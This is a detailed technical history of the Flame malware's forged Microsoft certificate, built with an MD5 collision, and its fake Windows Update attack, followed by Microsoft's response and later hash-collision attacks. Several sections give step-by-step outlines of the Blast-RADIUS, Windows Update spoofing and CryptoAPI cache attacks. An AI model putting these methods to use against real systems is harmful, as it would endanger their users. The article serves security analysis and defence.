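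Only the first two changes in the table would have permanently protected every version of Windows, and both concern what the licensing CAs were allowed to do. Limiting the customer's certificate would have stopped an ordinary customer from signing code on Windows XP, but not a forger, who writes the new certificate and can leave out any restriction in the original. Flame's creators removed the Hydra extension this way and could have removed an EKU field just as easily. They could not alter the CA certificates higher up the chain, so a limit there would have applied to the forged certificate too.

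## How Flame's authors used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate

To sign code for newer versions of Windows, Flame's creators had to keep the Hydra extension from taking effect. They could not delete it, because Microsoft's licensing service put it at the end of every certificate, where the forged certificate had to be identical to its sibling. They therefore hid it inside another field, which Windows ignored.

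### The certificate named "MS"

Microsoft published the full contents of the forged certificate. The table compares its fields with those of a genuine licence certificate.

| Field | Forged certificate | Genuine licence certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 7038 (1b7e in hexadecimal) | A ten-byte number |
| Issuer | Microsoft LSRA PA | Microsoft LSRA PA |
| Valid until | 19 February 2012 | 19 February 2012 |
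| Owner's name | MS | Terminal Services LS |
| Public key | 2,048-bit RSA key | The customer's RSA key |
| Issuer Unique Identifier | 887 bytes | Absent |
| Extensions | None | Five, including the critical Hydra extension |

The Issuer Unique Identifier is an obsolete field that was meant to distinguish between issuers with the same name. No Microsoft software uses it. Microsoft's investigators expected it to contain random data, but from byte 281 onwards they found the sibling certificate's own X.509 extensions, correctly encoded. These included the address of the sibling's revocation list and the Hydra extension.

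Every field in a certificate begins with a code for its type and a number giving its length. The forged certificate gave the length of the Issuer Unique Identifier as 887 bytes, so the field ran to the end of the signed data. Windows skipped those bytes and found no extensions after them. The Hydra extension was still marked as critical, but it was inside the skipped bytes, so Windows never read the mark.

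The certificate's start date is 19 February 2010, and CWI concluded that the attack apparently took place that month. But Flame's creators wrote the start date themselves and could have chosen any date. Stevens argues that they are unlikely to have chosen one far in the future. They could easily have backdated the certificate, though, so Microsoft may have signed the sibling certificate after February 2010.

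### Two certificates with the same digest

The sibling certificate is lost, but its layout is fairly clear from the forged certificate and from genuine licence certificates. The byte positions below come from adding up the field lengths.

| Position in the signed data | Sibling, which Microsoft signed | Forged certificate, which Microsoft never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0–511: different beginnings | Ten-byte serial number; name "Terminal Services LS"; first part of the modulus | Serial number 7038; name "MS"; complete 2,048-bit key; first 11 bytes of the Issuer Unique Identifier |
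| Bytes 512–767: four collision blocks | Next 256 bytes of the modulus | Inside the Issuer Unique Identifier |
| Bytes 768–1387: identical | Last 9 bytes of the modulus; rest of the key; five extensions, including Hydra | The same bytes, still inside the Issuer Unique Identifier |

The four blocks make MD5's intermediate values equal, and the last 620 bytes keep them equal, so Microsoft's signature on the sibling is also valid for the forgery. The RapidSSL forgery used the same design, but with an old comment field instead of the Issuer Unique Identifier.

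The sibling's key must have been longer than 2,048 bits, because the four blocks and the 9 bytes after them take up 265 bytes and a 2,048-bit modulus has only 256. If the sibling had the usual name and a ten-byte serial number, a 4,096-bit key makes the lengths match exactly. The licensing service therefore seems to have accepted longer keys than RapidSSL's customers could rely on using, which left room for a fourth block. A fifth would not have fit because the forged certificate's own fields took up the first 501 bytes.

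Space in the forged certificate was tight, so Flame's creators may have saved four bytes by using an older, shorter code for the signature algorithm. A certificate identifies this algorithm twice, once inside the signed data and once outside, and the forged one has the shorter code only inside. The X.509 rules require the two codes to match, but Windows accepted the certificate anyway.

### Hitting the right millisecond

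The attacker had to predict all of the sibling certificate's content before the collision blocks, but only the length of what came after them. Microsoft described this more loosely, as having to predict the entire content. The prediction was difficult because Microsoft's server chose the serial number and the start date, which both came before the blocks.

The serial number had three parts: four bytes for the milliseconds since the server started, two for a fixed CA number, and four for a running count of certificates. Alex Sotirov of Trail of Bits, who had worked on the RapidSSL forgery, worked out this format from three genuine certificates and presented his findings at the SummerCon conference in New York on 9 June 2012.

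| Issued (GMT) | Serial number, split into its parts | Time since the server started | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2010, 19:21:36 | 14515b02 – 0000 – 00000008 | 340,876,034 ms (3 days, 22 hours, 41 minutes) | 8 |
| 19 July 2010, 13:41:52 | 33f359ca – 0000 – 000525e0 | 871,586,250 ms (10 days, 2 hours, 6 minutes) | 337,376 |
| 9 January 2011, 20:48:22 | 47670439 – 0000 – 000ea2e3 | 1,197,933,625 ms (13 days, 20 hours, 45 minutes) | 959,203 |

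The numbers are in hexadecimal, so the second count, 525e0, is 5 × 65,536 + 37 × 256 + 224 = 337,376. The times are correct only if the millisecond counter, which resets to zero every 49.7 days, had not reset.

Anyone who requested a certificate could read both counters from it. To prepare for a request three days later, an attacker would add 259,200,000 to the millisecond counter and estimate how far the certificate count would rise. Microsoft issued a certificate every 37 seconds on average between the first two samples, and every 24 seconds between the last two. RapidSSL had issued about one every five minutes. At Microsoft's rates the count would rise by roughly 7,000 to 11,000 in three days, so the attackers would have had to choose a number above their estimate and submit their own requests until the count reached it. If they carried out the attack in February 2010, this was much easier,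 because the count had reached only 8 by the 23rd and few other customers would have been adding to it.

The milliseconds were harder to get right. The time a request takes to cross the internet varies slightly, and a busy server takes longer to process it. If these delays varied evenly over a tenth of a second, only one attempt in 100 would succeed, however carefully the attackers timed it. The RapidSSL group only had to hit the right second, and still needed four weekends. Each miss also wasted a collision. A server restart would have reset the millisecond counter to zero and made every prepared collision useless, and the samples show at least two restarts in 2010.

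Sotirov estimated that Flame's forgery cost 10 to 100 times as much as the RapidSSL one. Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says* gives his figure for the RapidSSL attack as $20,000 on Amazon's cloud, which puts Flame's at $200,000 to $2 million. Stevens told the same reporter that Sotirov was right about the time window, which would have raised the cost significantly. But he didn't accept the dollar figure, because Sotirov had assumed that each attempt cost about the same as in the RapidSSL attack, and nobody yet knew how Flame's collision method worked. The $20,000 figure is also uncertain, since Stevens estimated that repeating the RapidSSL attack would cost only about $2,700.

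Sotirov also wondered whether the attackers had used a computer close to Microsoft's server to make delays vary less. That could have saved them a great many attempts, but there is no evidence either way.

### Recovering part of the lost sibling

After Flame's discovery, only the forged certificate was available. Comparing it with the certificate it collided with would have proved the collision. Stevens instead used a technique he calls counter-cryptanalysis, which detects a collision attack from just one of the two colliding files.

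The technique depends on two regularities in the known attacks on MD5. Only a small number of differences between two blocks are useful to an attacker. And at some point in the middle of MD5's 64 steps, the calculations for the two blocks either agree completely or differ only in the highest bit of each 32-bit word. Stevens's program goes through a file block by block and tries every known combination of these differences:

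1. It changes the block by one of the useful differences, which gives a candidate for the sibling's block.
2. It runs MD5 on the original block up to the middle step and changes the working values there by the expected difference.
3. From that step, it runs the candidate's calculation forwards to the end and backwards to the start.
4. It checks whether both blocks produce the same intermediate hash value. If they do, it has found the last block of a collision.

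Step 3 is possible because anyone who knows the block can run MD5's steps in reverse. Reversing them also gives the sibling's hash value from just before the block, so the program can then look for the previous block.

Stevens listed 222 combinations from the published research, and checking a file takes about 224 times as long as hashing it. False alarms are practically impossible, because a wrong guess produces an essentially random 128-bit value that would have to match the real one by chance. He had written a test version in 2008. When people asked him to check the "MS" certificate, the test version found four collision blocks in 0.03 seconds.

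The program recovered the sibling's four blocks, and the forged certificate contains everything that came after them. The sibling's first 512 bytes are still missing, including the serial number that would show when Microsoft signed it.

Stevens proposed building this check into the software that verifies signatures, so that computers could keep accepting old MD5 signatures while rejecting forged ones. A Windows computer with the check would have rejected Flame's certificate. The program detected Flame's collision method, which was unknown at the time, because the method used the same block differences as Wang and colleagues' first MD5 collision of 2004. The program would miss an attack whose differences were not on its list. Fillinger and Stevens say that the check cannot replace moving to a better hash function.

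### How the collision worked

With both sets of blocks, Fillinger and Stevens could reconstruct much of the method. It had the same two stages as the published attacks.

The first stage, called a birthday search, finds a short string to add to each of the two beginnings so that the blocks can cancel the remaining difference between the hash values. In Flame's certificate, this string must be somewhere in the 11 bytes before the first block.

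The second stage produces the blocks, which cryptographers call near-collision blocks. Each certificate has its own version of Flame's four blocks, but the two versions differ in only 13 of 2,048 bits.

MD5's intermediate hash value consists of four 32-bit words. Fillinger and Stevens list the values for both certificates, and the table shows how many bits differ.

| Stage | First word | Second word | Third word | Fourth word | Total |
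|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the birthday search | 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| After block 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 29 |
| After block 2 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| After block 3 | 1 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 29 |
| After block 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total goes up and down because the blocks work in pairs. Blocks 1 and 2 together remove the differences in the first and fourth words and leave a single differing bit in the third. Parts of the second word change more or less at random, and that word ends up with more differences than before. Blocks 3 and 4 then remove all the remaining differences.

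This reduced the computation needed for the early blocks. In 2013, Stevens assumed that each block had to produce one exact difference, which would require at least 2^44 MD5 calculations for the second block. If many results for the second word are acceptable, the block takes only about 2^39.7.

To find a block, the attacker first works out a differential path, a detailed plan of how the differences should spread and cancel over the 64 steps. The path sets conditions on hundreds of individual bits, and the attacker searches for a block that meets them. A shortcut called a tunnel speeds up the search by letting the attacker change certain bits without disturbing the first 24 steps. Each such bit doubles the number of candidates the attacker gets from one partial solution.

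### What each collision cost

A single example does not show exactly how Flame's creators set up their search, so Fillinger and Stevens calculated the expected amount of computation for several possible settings. The last column compares each amount with that of the best published method.

| Method | MD5 calculations | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best published method, limited to four blocks | 2^44.55 | 1 |
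| Flame's method with the best possible settings | 2^46.6 | 4 |
| Flame's method with the settings that best fit the certificate | 2^49.3 | 27 |
| Brute force | 2^64.85 | 1.3 million |

The best fit corresponds to about 40,000 hours on one processor core for one collision. To finish an attempt in three days, the attackers would have needed about 560 cores, which Fillinger and Stevens call "large but not unreasonable even for academic research groups". The attackers probably needed many collisions. At three days each, 100 attempts in a row on 560 cores would have taken 300 days, or a month with ten times as many cores.

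These figures partly settle the disagreement between Sotirov and Stevens. Each attempt on RapidSSL took roughly 2^51 calculations because there was room for only three blocks. If the best fit is right, a Flame attempt took about a third as many, so it was reasonable for Sotirov to assume that each attempt took a similar amount of computation. His factor of 10 to 100 still depends on how many attempts the attackers needed, which nobody knows.

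More than 99% of the work in the best fit goes into the birthday search. The attackers could have reduced the total work by making the blocks remove more of the difference. *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware* (Fillinger, 2013) suggests that they wanted speed on highly parallel hardware, such as graphics processors, which suits the birthday search better than the search for blocks. On such hardware, Flame's method might have finished sooner than the published one despite needing more calculations.

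### How good were Flame's cryptanalysts?

In June 2012, within days of analysing the certificate, Stevens said that designing the new method had "required world-class cryptanalysis". He based this mainly on the method being new. Three years later, after a detailed reconstruction of the method, he and Fillinger found "no indications at all of superior techniques". The reconstruction showed that several parts of the method were worse than what anyone could download.

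The differential paths are the clearest case. Stevens used HashClash, software he had released in June 2009, to look for a replacement for Flame's first path. He found one with 266 conditions over the first 24 steps, compared with 328 in Flame's. Fewer conditions make a suitable block easier to find. HashClash could also produce a path with about 276 conditions in 15 seconds on an ordinary PC. Flame's creators seem to have joined the two halves of each path inefficiently. Fillinger estimates that they had to examine about 8,000 times as many combinations as the published method does.

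The attackers also made less use of tunnels than they could have. The four blocks had 7, 13, 10 and 9 usable tunnel bits, though their paths allowed 17 or 18. Chance alone would have given between four and five, so the attackers clearly used them.

Fillinger and Stevens doubt that the attackers were hiding better techniques, because nobody outside knew then that one certificate could reveal so much about the method behind it. Attackers worried about this could have used HashClash, which would not have pointed to anyone in particular.

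Oddly, Flame's authors didn't use HashClash, the free software Stevens released in 2009. He guesses that they began work after the first chosen-prefix collision appeared in 2007 and before that release, so they may already have had a working method when HashClash came out. His guess fits the evidence well.

Raw computing power could not have replaced this expertise. An anonymous reviewer of the 2015 paper pointed out that attackers who could do 2^64.85 calculations in a reasonable time would not have needed a new method. At the speed Fillinger and Stevens assume, each brute-force attempt would have taken about 220,000 years on one core. So Flame's creators probably did not have that much computing power available for this project.

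The certificate shows that Flame's creators had specialists who could develop their own attack on MD5, and enough computers and patience to repeat it until a request arrived in the right millisecond. This is consistent with a government agency, but the mathematics is not evidence of one, since a good university group could have done the same calculation. The forgery also doesn't show the best they could do, because they needed a certificate that Windows would accept, and a more efficient method would not have given them a better one.

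### What a collision costs now

MD5 collisions have become much cheaper since Flame. In *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful* (2024), Goldberg, Haller and colleagues computed chosen-prefix collisions in about five minutes on 47 computers, most of them seven to ten years old and one with four graphics processors. They estimate that renting more computing power than this would cost about $50 an hour, so a collision would cost a few dollars, even allowing for the 43% of runs they abandoned partway.

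Their attack, known as Blast-RADIUS, was on a protocol that routers, firewalls and other network devices use to ask a central server whether someone may log in. The server answers "accept" or "reject" and attaches an MD5 digest of its answer and a secret that it shares with the device. An attacker between the two can turn a rejection into an acceptance:

1. The attacker tries to log in with a wrong password and intercepts the device's request, which contains a random number.
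2. Using that number, the attacker computes a collision between the rejection that the server will send and the acceptance that the attacker wants.
3. The attacker puts the rejection's half of the collision data into a field that the server has to copy into its answer, and sends the request on.
4. The server rejects the password and attaches its digest.
5. The attacker moves the digest to the forged acceptance, and the device lets them in.

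The secret comes last in the data that the server hashes, so it acts as a shared ending that the attacker does not need to know. Many devices stop waiting after 30 or 60 seconds, so Goldberg and colleagues had to extend the limit for some tests. But a Cisco firewall accepted a forged answer within its own maximum of 300 seconds. Goldberg and colleagues expect an attacker with specialised hardware could be tens to hundreds of times faster.

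The random number does not protect RADIUS because the attacker sees it before the server calculates the digest, whereas a CA's random serial numbers still work because the attacker sees them only after the CA has signed. Faster collisions have made predictable serial numbers more dangerous. If each collision had taken five minutes, Flame's creators could have made almost 300 attempts a day and would have had to predict the count only a few minutes ahead.

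SHA-1 is also weaker than it was in Flame's day. Leurent and Peyrin announced the first chosen-prefix collision for it in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020). The calculation took about 2^63.4 SHA-1 operations, or two months on 900 graphics processors. Renting the processors cost $75,000, and they thought a repeat would cost $45,000. They used the collision to make two encryption keys in different people's names, so that a signature vouching for one person's key was also valid for the other's. According to Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It’s Finally Time to Ditch It*, they expected the price to fall to about $10,000 by 2025, which is less than Sotirov's estimate for the RapidSSL attack.

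Nobody has come close to this with SHA-256, which has 64 steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, attacked a version cut down to 37 steps. In November 2026, *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* described an attack on 39 steps that would take about 2^98.7 operations, some 40 billion times as many as the SHA-1 collision took. Nobody has run it in full, and it would not produce the chosen-prefix collision that a forger needs.

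Published attacks show only the most computation a collision should need, because someone may be keeping a better method secret, as Flame's creators did. AI may also help people find new weaknesses faster. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the two companies confirmed in December 2026 that their researchers had found such weaknesses while testing AI models, although the US government's standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected.

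## How Flame posed as Windows Update on a local network

The forged certificate let Flame's creators sign files that Windows would accept as Microsoft's, but they still had to deliver those files. Windows computers request updates from Microsoft's servers, which the attackers did not control, so they had to intercept the requests and answer them themselves. According to Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2718704* (2012), an attacker could spoof Windows Update only by combining an unauthorised certificate with a man-in-the-middle attack.

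### Three modules

Many organisations send their web traffic through a proxy, a machine that fetches pages for other computers and can filter or store them. Windows can find the proxy automatically, so nobody has to enter its address on every computer. A computer with this setting asks the local network for a machine called "wpad", short for Web Proxy Auto-Discovery, and downloads a script from it that specifies which proxy to use for which sites. Any machine on the network can answer to that name and redirect the computer's web traffic. McAfee's *Spreading the Flame* points out that people had publicly discussed this kind of redirection many times.

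Kaspersky's *Flame* describes three modules that exploited the "wpad" lookup. One of them, SNACK, listened to the local network and replied with the infected machine's own address when a neighbouring computer asked for "wpad". The operators could also restrict SNACK to answering computers on a list of addresses.

MUNCH, a web server on the infected machine, supplied the proxy script and later the false update. It did not start if the machine was running antivirus software, a firewall or a network monitor that might alert the victim.

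GADGET coordinated the other two by responding to events that they reported, such as an attack on another machine.

Accounts differ on how much of the victim's traffic Flame diverted. eWeek's *Flame Spoofed the Windows Update Mechanism to Infect Computers* quotes the security company Symantec as saying that all of the victim's web traffic went through the infected machine. But Kaspersky found that the script named the infected machine as a proxy only for sites on a list. The list contained MD5 hashes of the site names. Kaspersky matched eight of them to Microsoft's update and download addresses but did not identify every hash, so the list may have included other sites. Kaspersky's account is more detailed, and diverting only a few sites would have been less noticeable.

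### From an update check to an infection

Suppose that a fully patched Windows 7 computer is on the same office network as an infected machine, and looks for its proxy automatically. The infection then goes like this:

1. The computer asks for "wpad". SNACK answers, and the computer downloads the proxy script from MUNCH.
2. The computer checks for updates. Because of the script, it sends the request to MUNCH.
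3. MUNCH checks that the request comes from Microsoft's update software and that it has an answer prepared for the file requested.
4. MUNCH offers an update called "Desktop Gadget Platform", which supposedly lets the user display gadgets on the desktop.
5. Windows checks the signatures, follows the forged certificate's chain to Microsoft's root and runs a small program, WuSetupV.exe, without a warning.
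6. This program collects general information about the computer, such as its time zone, and requests a file from a machine with an invented name. SNACK answers to that name too, so the request goes to MUNCH, which sends Flame's main module.
7. The program saves the main module, loads it and starts its installation routine.

Only the update files needed a signature that Windows would accept as Microsoft's. After Windows allowed the downloader to run, the downloader itself fetched Flame's main module, so the operators could deliver new versions of Flame without signing another update.

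Kaspersky lists 15 prepared answers for different versions of Windows and its update software. Flame's creators had signed seven of them with the forged certificate, including those that contained malicious code. Another six were apparently genuine files that Microsoft had signed between 2005 and 2009, and two had no signature. An update check involves several files, and some seem only to direct the client to the next one, so the attackers could use Microsoft's own copies unchanged. The signatures on these files were real, but they showed only that Microsoft had once signed each file, not that Microsoft had sent it this time or that it belonged with the other files in the same update.

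The attackers used the same forged certificate to sign their files for every version of Windows they attacked, including Windows XP, where a genuine licence certificate would have worked.

### Why encryption did not help

Windows Update could use HTTPS, which encrypts a web connection and requires the server to present a certificate for its address. MUNCH had no such certificate, and the forged one was not valid for identifying a website.

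Flame got around HTTPS by forcing the update client to fall back to ordinary HTTP, as Fillinger and Stevens explain. HTTP does not encrypt traffic or check who the server is. A man-in-the-middle can always make an encrypted connection fail, for instance by refusing to complete it. If the client then retries over HTTP, HTTPS gives it no protection against that attacker.

Allowing unencrypted downloads over plain HTTP made some sense as long as the signature check never failed, because a computer can check a signed file the same way whether it came from Microsoft or from a company's own update server. On a network with automatic proxy detection, an attacker who already controlled one machine could become the man-in-the-middle just by answering a request for a name, which left the signature as the only serious obstacle.

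The signature check was also broader than it needed to be. Ryan Hurst's blog page *Testing OCSP Stapling* explains that the standard Windows check that code comes from Microsoft compares the root at the top of the chain with a list of Microsoft roots. This does not distinguish the people who sign updates from the licensing service. A program can be stricter by "pinning", or accepting only keys or certificates chosen in advance. It appeared to Hurst, who had left Microsoft and was judging from outside, that Windows Update had not used pinning before June 2012. If it had accepted only the CAs that Microsoft used for updates, it would have rejected Flame's files, because the forged certificate's chain ran through the licensing CAs. Microsoft tightened the client's checks after Flame.

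### A signature that outlived its certificate

The dates in Flame's files and in the analyses by Kaspersky, McAfee and Microsoft give a rough history of the attack.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 February 2010 | Start date on the forged certificate |
| 27 December 2010 | Flame's developers compile the downloader |
| 28 December 2010 | They sign the downloader and several other update files |
| 11 January 2011 | They package the downloader as an update |
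| 10 November 2011 | They sign another setup package |
| 19 February 2012 | The forged certificate expires |
| 27–28 May 2012 | Three groups announce the discovery of Flame |
| 3 June 2012 | Microsoft announces that parts of Flame carry signatures that appear to be its own, and releases an update to block the certificates |

The first known signature came ten months after the certificate's start date, although Flame was already circulating in early 2010. The malware may have spread in other ways during those months or used signed files that nobody has found, or the attackers may have backdated the certificate.

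The attackers were still developing the attack in November 2011. Judging by the requests each package answered, one of the December 2010 packages was for English versions of Windows XP, while the November 2011 package also covered other languages, Windows 2000 and a server edition.

The certificate expired three months before Flame was announced, but files the attackers had already signed still passed the signature check. McAfee examined the downloader with SigCheck, a tool from Microsoft's Sysinternals suite, and found a valid signature dated 28 December 2010.

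Windows accepts such signatures on purpose, because people use software for longer than a signing certificate normally lasts. Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2749655 and timestamping* (2012) describes three of the checks that Windows makes on signed code:

- The certificate must lead to a trusted root.
- Nobody may have revoked the certificate.
- The certificate must still be within its dates, or a timestamp must show that the signer used it before it expired.

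The last rule also affected Microsoft's own software. In the summer of 2012, Microsoft put faulty timestamps on some genuine updates and had to sign them again, because Windows would have rejected them once their signing certificate expired.

A timestamp is a second signature, added by a server that certifies the time. Microsoft's *Time Stamping Authenticode Signatures* explains how a developer gets one. The signing tool sends the original signature to the server, which signs it together with the current time. The tool then attaches the result to the file. The server receives only the original signature, not the program, so it cannot check whether the program is malicious.

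SigCheck's result therefore suggests that Flame's creators got a timestamp for their downloader, probably from an ordinary timestamping service. They could not have made one with the forged certificate, which was not valid for timestamping. If the timestamp was genuine, the signing date is more reliable than most dates in Flame, because the attackers could change the clocks on their own computers but not the timestamping service's clock. The compile date would have been easy to fake, but it fits with a signature made the next day.

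The certificate expired on 19 February 2012, so the attackers could no longer get timestamps from within its validity period for new files. This probably mattered little to them, because the old downloader could still install new versions of Flame.

### Where the attack could spread

The false update could not bring Flame into an organisation by itself. According to Kaspersky, it spread Flame from an infected machine to others on the same network, and only to those that detected their proxy automatically. Nobody knew how the first machine in each organisation was infected. Kaspersky suspected targeted attacks but had not seen one. Mikko Hyppönen thought the operators might also have used the false update for the initial infection of a particular system, but they would still have needed another way to intercept its connection.

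Flame could also spread through local networks by exploiting the Windows printing flaw that Stuxnet had used, or by creating tasks on remote machines. If a user with administrative rights over the network's central server ran Flame, it could create accounts on other computers and copy itself to them. The false update did not need an administrator's rights, and it was especially useful against fully patched machines, where the printing flaw no longer worked.

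The operators limited Flame's spread. Kaspersky found that they appeared to order replication themselves, and that most of the infection routines stopped after a set number of attacks. The operators seemed to infect a few dozen machines at a time, study the data, remove Flame from the uninteresting ones and begin again. They could uninstall it with a module that erased every trace. Fillinger and Stevens suggest that this restraint may be one reason Flame went undetected for so long.

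Hyppönen wrote that criminals could have infected millions of computers with the same technique. That is plausible for a worm that combined the certificate with other ways of getting into new networks, because Flame's method alone worked only on networks where a machine was already infected.

### How the forgery came to light

Microsoft had little chance of detecting the attack from its own records. The licensing service had signed only the sibling certificate, and MUNCH answered the victims' update requests before they reached Microsoft. One of the eight addresses Kaspersky identified seems, from its name, to have collected update statistics, so Flame may have intercepted those as well.

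After outside laboratories found Flame on victims' machines, Kaspersky's researchers searched its code for a zero-day, which they suspected was how it infected fully patched computers. Meanwhile, Microsoft examined the malware and found a file with a valid signature that traced back to Microsoft's own root certificate. The file's signing certificate had no extensions, which was unusual for a certificate from the licensing service. This led Microsoft's analysts to the hidden data and the collision.

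Six days after Kaspersky's announcement, Microsoft disclosed the misuse of its certificates. Kaspersky then confirmed that the false update had infected the patched machines. By then, almost 17 months had passed since Flame's developers packaged the downloader.

Kaspersky called the false update "better than any zero-day exploit" and compared it to a "god mode" cheat code in a game. A zero-day exploit makes a program do something its designers did not intend, and it stops working once they fix the flaw. With Flame, the Windows update client worked as designed when it requested a file, found a valid signature and installed the file. Keeping Windows fully patched did not help because no available patch changed the signature check.

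Kaspersky's comparison of the false update to a zero-day is fair for a computer that Flame could already reach. But the false update needed another infected computer on the same network and automatic proxy detection, while an ordinary zero-day might have worked without either. The false update also depended on one certificate, which Microsoft could block as soon as it knew about it.

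## How Microsoft withdrew trust, and why that is harder in firmware

Microsoft blocked the certificates behind Flame on 3 June 2012 and had released a stricter version of its update system by 8 June. It could act quickly because Windows keeps its list of distrusted certificates as ordinary data, which an update can change. PCs also hold certificates in their firmware, the software that runs before Windows, and some have a key recorded in the hardware, where nobody can replace it. In 2024 Microsoft began preparing to replace its firmware certificates, but some PCs will never get the new ones.

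### Blocking the licensing hierarchy

On 3 June, Microsoft published Security Advisory 2718704, which explained how to block the certificates, and released an update that blocked them automatically. It also stopped the licensing service from issuing certificates that could sign code.

The update added the licensing CAs to the Untrusted Store. Windows rejects any chain that contains a certificate in this store, even if every signature is valid. The advisory lists only three certificates, two for the Enforced Licensing Intermediate PCA and one for the Registration Authority CA below it. Customers' chains ran through these CAs, so three entries were enough to block both the genuine licence certificates and the forged one.

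Microsoft invalidated the whole licensing certificate hierarchy, "both present and past", and called this the fastest way to protect the largest number of customers. Existing client access licences kept working. Blocking only the forged certificate, named "MS", would have stopped the known Flame files, but Flame's creators might have had other forgeries, and on Windows XP anyone with a genuine licence certificate could still have signed code. Microsoft could hardly have distrusted Microsoft Root Authority, one level higher, because genuine Windows software also depended on that root.

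Ordinary revocation would have worked poorly here because it depends on a published list of revoked certificates, and Flame's certificate, like the RapidSSL forgery, gave no address for one. Windows, however, checks the Untrusted Store regardless of what the certificate contains.

### A new root for licensing

Microsoft then rebuilt the licensing service under a separate root that Windows computers do not trust. It issued no code-signing certificates in the new hierarchy and gave that hierarchy's certificates a new extended key usage (EKU) that covers only licensing.

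The new certificates used SHA-1, which was a reasonable choice in 2012, but in 2020 Leurent and Peyrin announced a chosen-prefix collision for it. Even so, nobody could have used a forged certificate in the new hierarchy to sign code that Windows would accept as Microsoft's, so a weakness in the service's hash function no longer endangered Windows.

### A certificate reserved for updates

Blocking the licensing CAs did not protect against similar mistakes elsewhere in Microsoft. Any other service under a Microsoft root might also have been issuing certificates that could sign code, and the update client would have accepted them.

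Microsoft therefore changed the client. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Hardens Windows Update After Flame Attacks* (2012), the new version would accept an update to itself only if Microsoft had signed it with a new certificate used for nothing else. These updates need particular protection because whoever replaces the client decides what it accepts afterwards. Microsoft also strengthened the client's connection to the update servers "in a similar way", which probably means the client became stricter about the servers' certificates too.

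Many organisations distribute updates to their computers from their own server, using Microsoft's Windows Server Update Services (WSUS). In *Further Hardening of WSUS Now Available* (2012), Microsoft announced a stricter version of WSUS on 8 June and told administrators to install the 3 June update first. This order was safer because the server would already reject the licensing certificates when it fetched the next update.

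The WSUS update went badly for some administrators. In comments under the announcement, one wrote that they had rebuilt their server, and another expected to reinstall more than 20. One server's database failed to run some of its own components "because the signature is not valid". The comments are anonymous and don't show how common the failures were, but within two weeks a commenter linked to a Microsoft page of fixes.

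### Sending the repair through Windows Update

Most computers got the 3 June update through Windows Update, the same system that Flame could imitate. A computer continued to trust the forged certificate until it installed that update.

An attacker between the computer and Microsoft could also withhold the update. On a network where Flame was active, the infected machine received its neighbours' update requests and could have replied that nothing new was available, so the computers at greatest risk were also the most likely to miss the update. A computer can use a signature to check that an update is genuine, but not to detect that one has been withheld.

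Microsoft offered administrators a partial way around this by publishing SHA-1 and SHA-2 hashes of the WSUS update and the new client files. An administrator could download a file, calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. This check helps only if the attacker cannot change the page that lists the hashes, so it is safer to read that page on a different network.

The update also did not clean machines that Flame had already infected, and software with full control of a computer could have removed the entries from the Untrusted Store. Windows 2000, which one of Flame's packages covered, had been out of support since July 2010 and did not get the update.

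The repair worked reasonably well anyway because Flame had few targets. Almost all of the roughly 900 million computers that used Microsoft's service were on networks where nobody was intercepting update requests, so the normal route was safe for them. Delivering the repair would have been much harder if the attackers had controlled the connections of a large share of these computers.

### When strict checks reject genuine updates

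A program that accepts only particular certificates can fail when their owner replaces them. In December 2014, a commenter on the WSUS announcement described a server that had stopped synchronising after the October patches, with an error that the certificate chain did not lead to a Microsoft root. Installing two missing patches fixed the problem.

Microsoft now warns other developers against this kind of strictness. *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* (2026) advises them to "validate trust, not certificate identity" by asking Windows whether a signature is valid. Some programs failed in Microsoft's tests because they expected a particular certificate or hash function. Microsoft plans to move Windows signatures to SHA-384 and 3,072-bit RSA keys by the end of 2026, and to signatures designed to resist quantum computers in 2027, so these programs could fail more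 than once.

This advice would not have stopped Flame, because Windows accepted the forged certificate as valid. But the update client is a special case because Microsoft both writes it and controls the certificates, so it can change them together. An outside developer may not hear about a new certificate until something breaks.

Even Microsoft has to replace its certificates before they expire. The ones that Windows uses to verify its update servers expire on 17 May or 19 June 2027, depending on the version, according to *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026). Most supported PCs will get the replacements automatically with their monthly updates. A PC that misses them will lose access to Windows Update, and someone will have to install the update another way, such as from Microsoft's catalogue. Computers that get their updates from a WSUS server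 are not affected.

### A forgotten use of MD5

Microsoft also restricted weak certificates in general. In August 2012 it released an update that made Windows reject RSA keys shorter than 1,024 bits, and began distributing it automatically that October. This ruled out keys like the 512-bit one in the licence certificate that Ryan Hurst examined. Microsoft did not start distributing its restriction on MD5 signatures automatically until February 2014.

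Neither update removed MD5 from the code that checks certificates. In October 2022 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2022-34689, a flaw in CryptoAPI that it had patched two months earlier. The US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported it.

CryptoAPI could keep certificates that it had already checked in a cache, to save checking them again. It recognised them by an MD5 fingerprint, a digest of the whole certificate. If a new certificate had the same fingerprint as one in the cache, CryptoAPI assumed it was the same certificate and skipped the check. Tomer Peled and Yoni Rozenshein of the internet company Akamai published a working attack in January 2023:

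1. The attacker takes a website's genuine certificate and adds collision data in a part that the CA's signature does not cover, so the signature stays valid.
2. The attacker makes a second certificate that has the same MD5 fingerprint but contains the attacker's own public key.
3. The attacker sends the victim the altered genuine certificate. CryptoAPI checks it, finds it valid and stores it in the cache.
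4. The attacker sends the second certificate. CryptoAPI finds the fingerprint in the cache and accepts the certificate without checking its signature.

This was easier than Flame's forgery in one important way, because the attacker did not need a CA to sign anything and so did not have to predict a serial number or time a request to the millisecond. The CA's SHA-256 signature on the genuine certificate gave no protection, because the weak hash was in the victim's own software.

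The practical danger was limited because the attack worked only against programs that used this cache. The Akamai researchers demonstrated it on Chrome 48, which was about seven years old by then.

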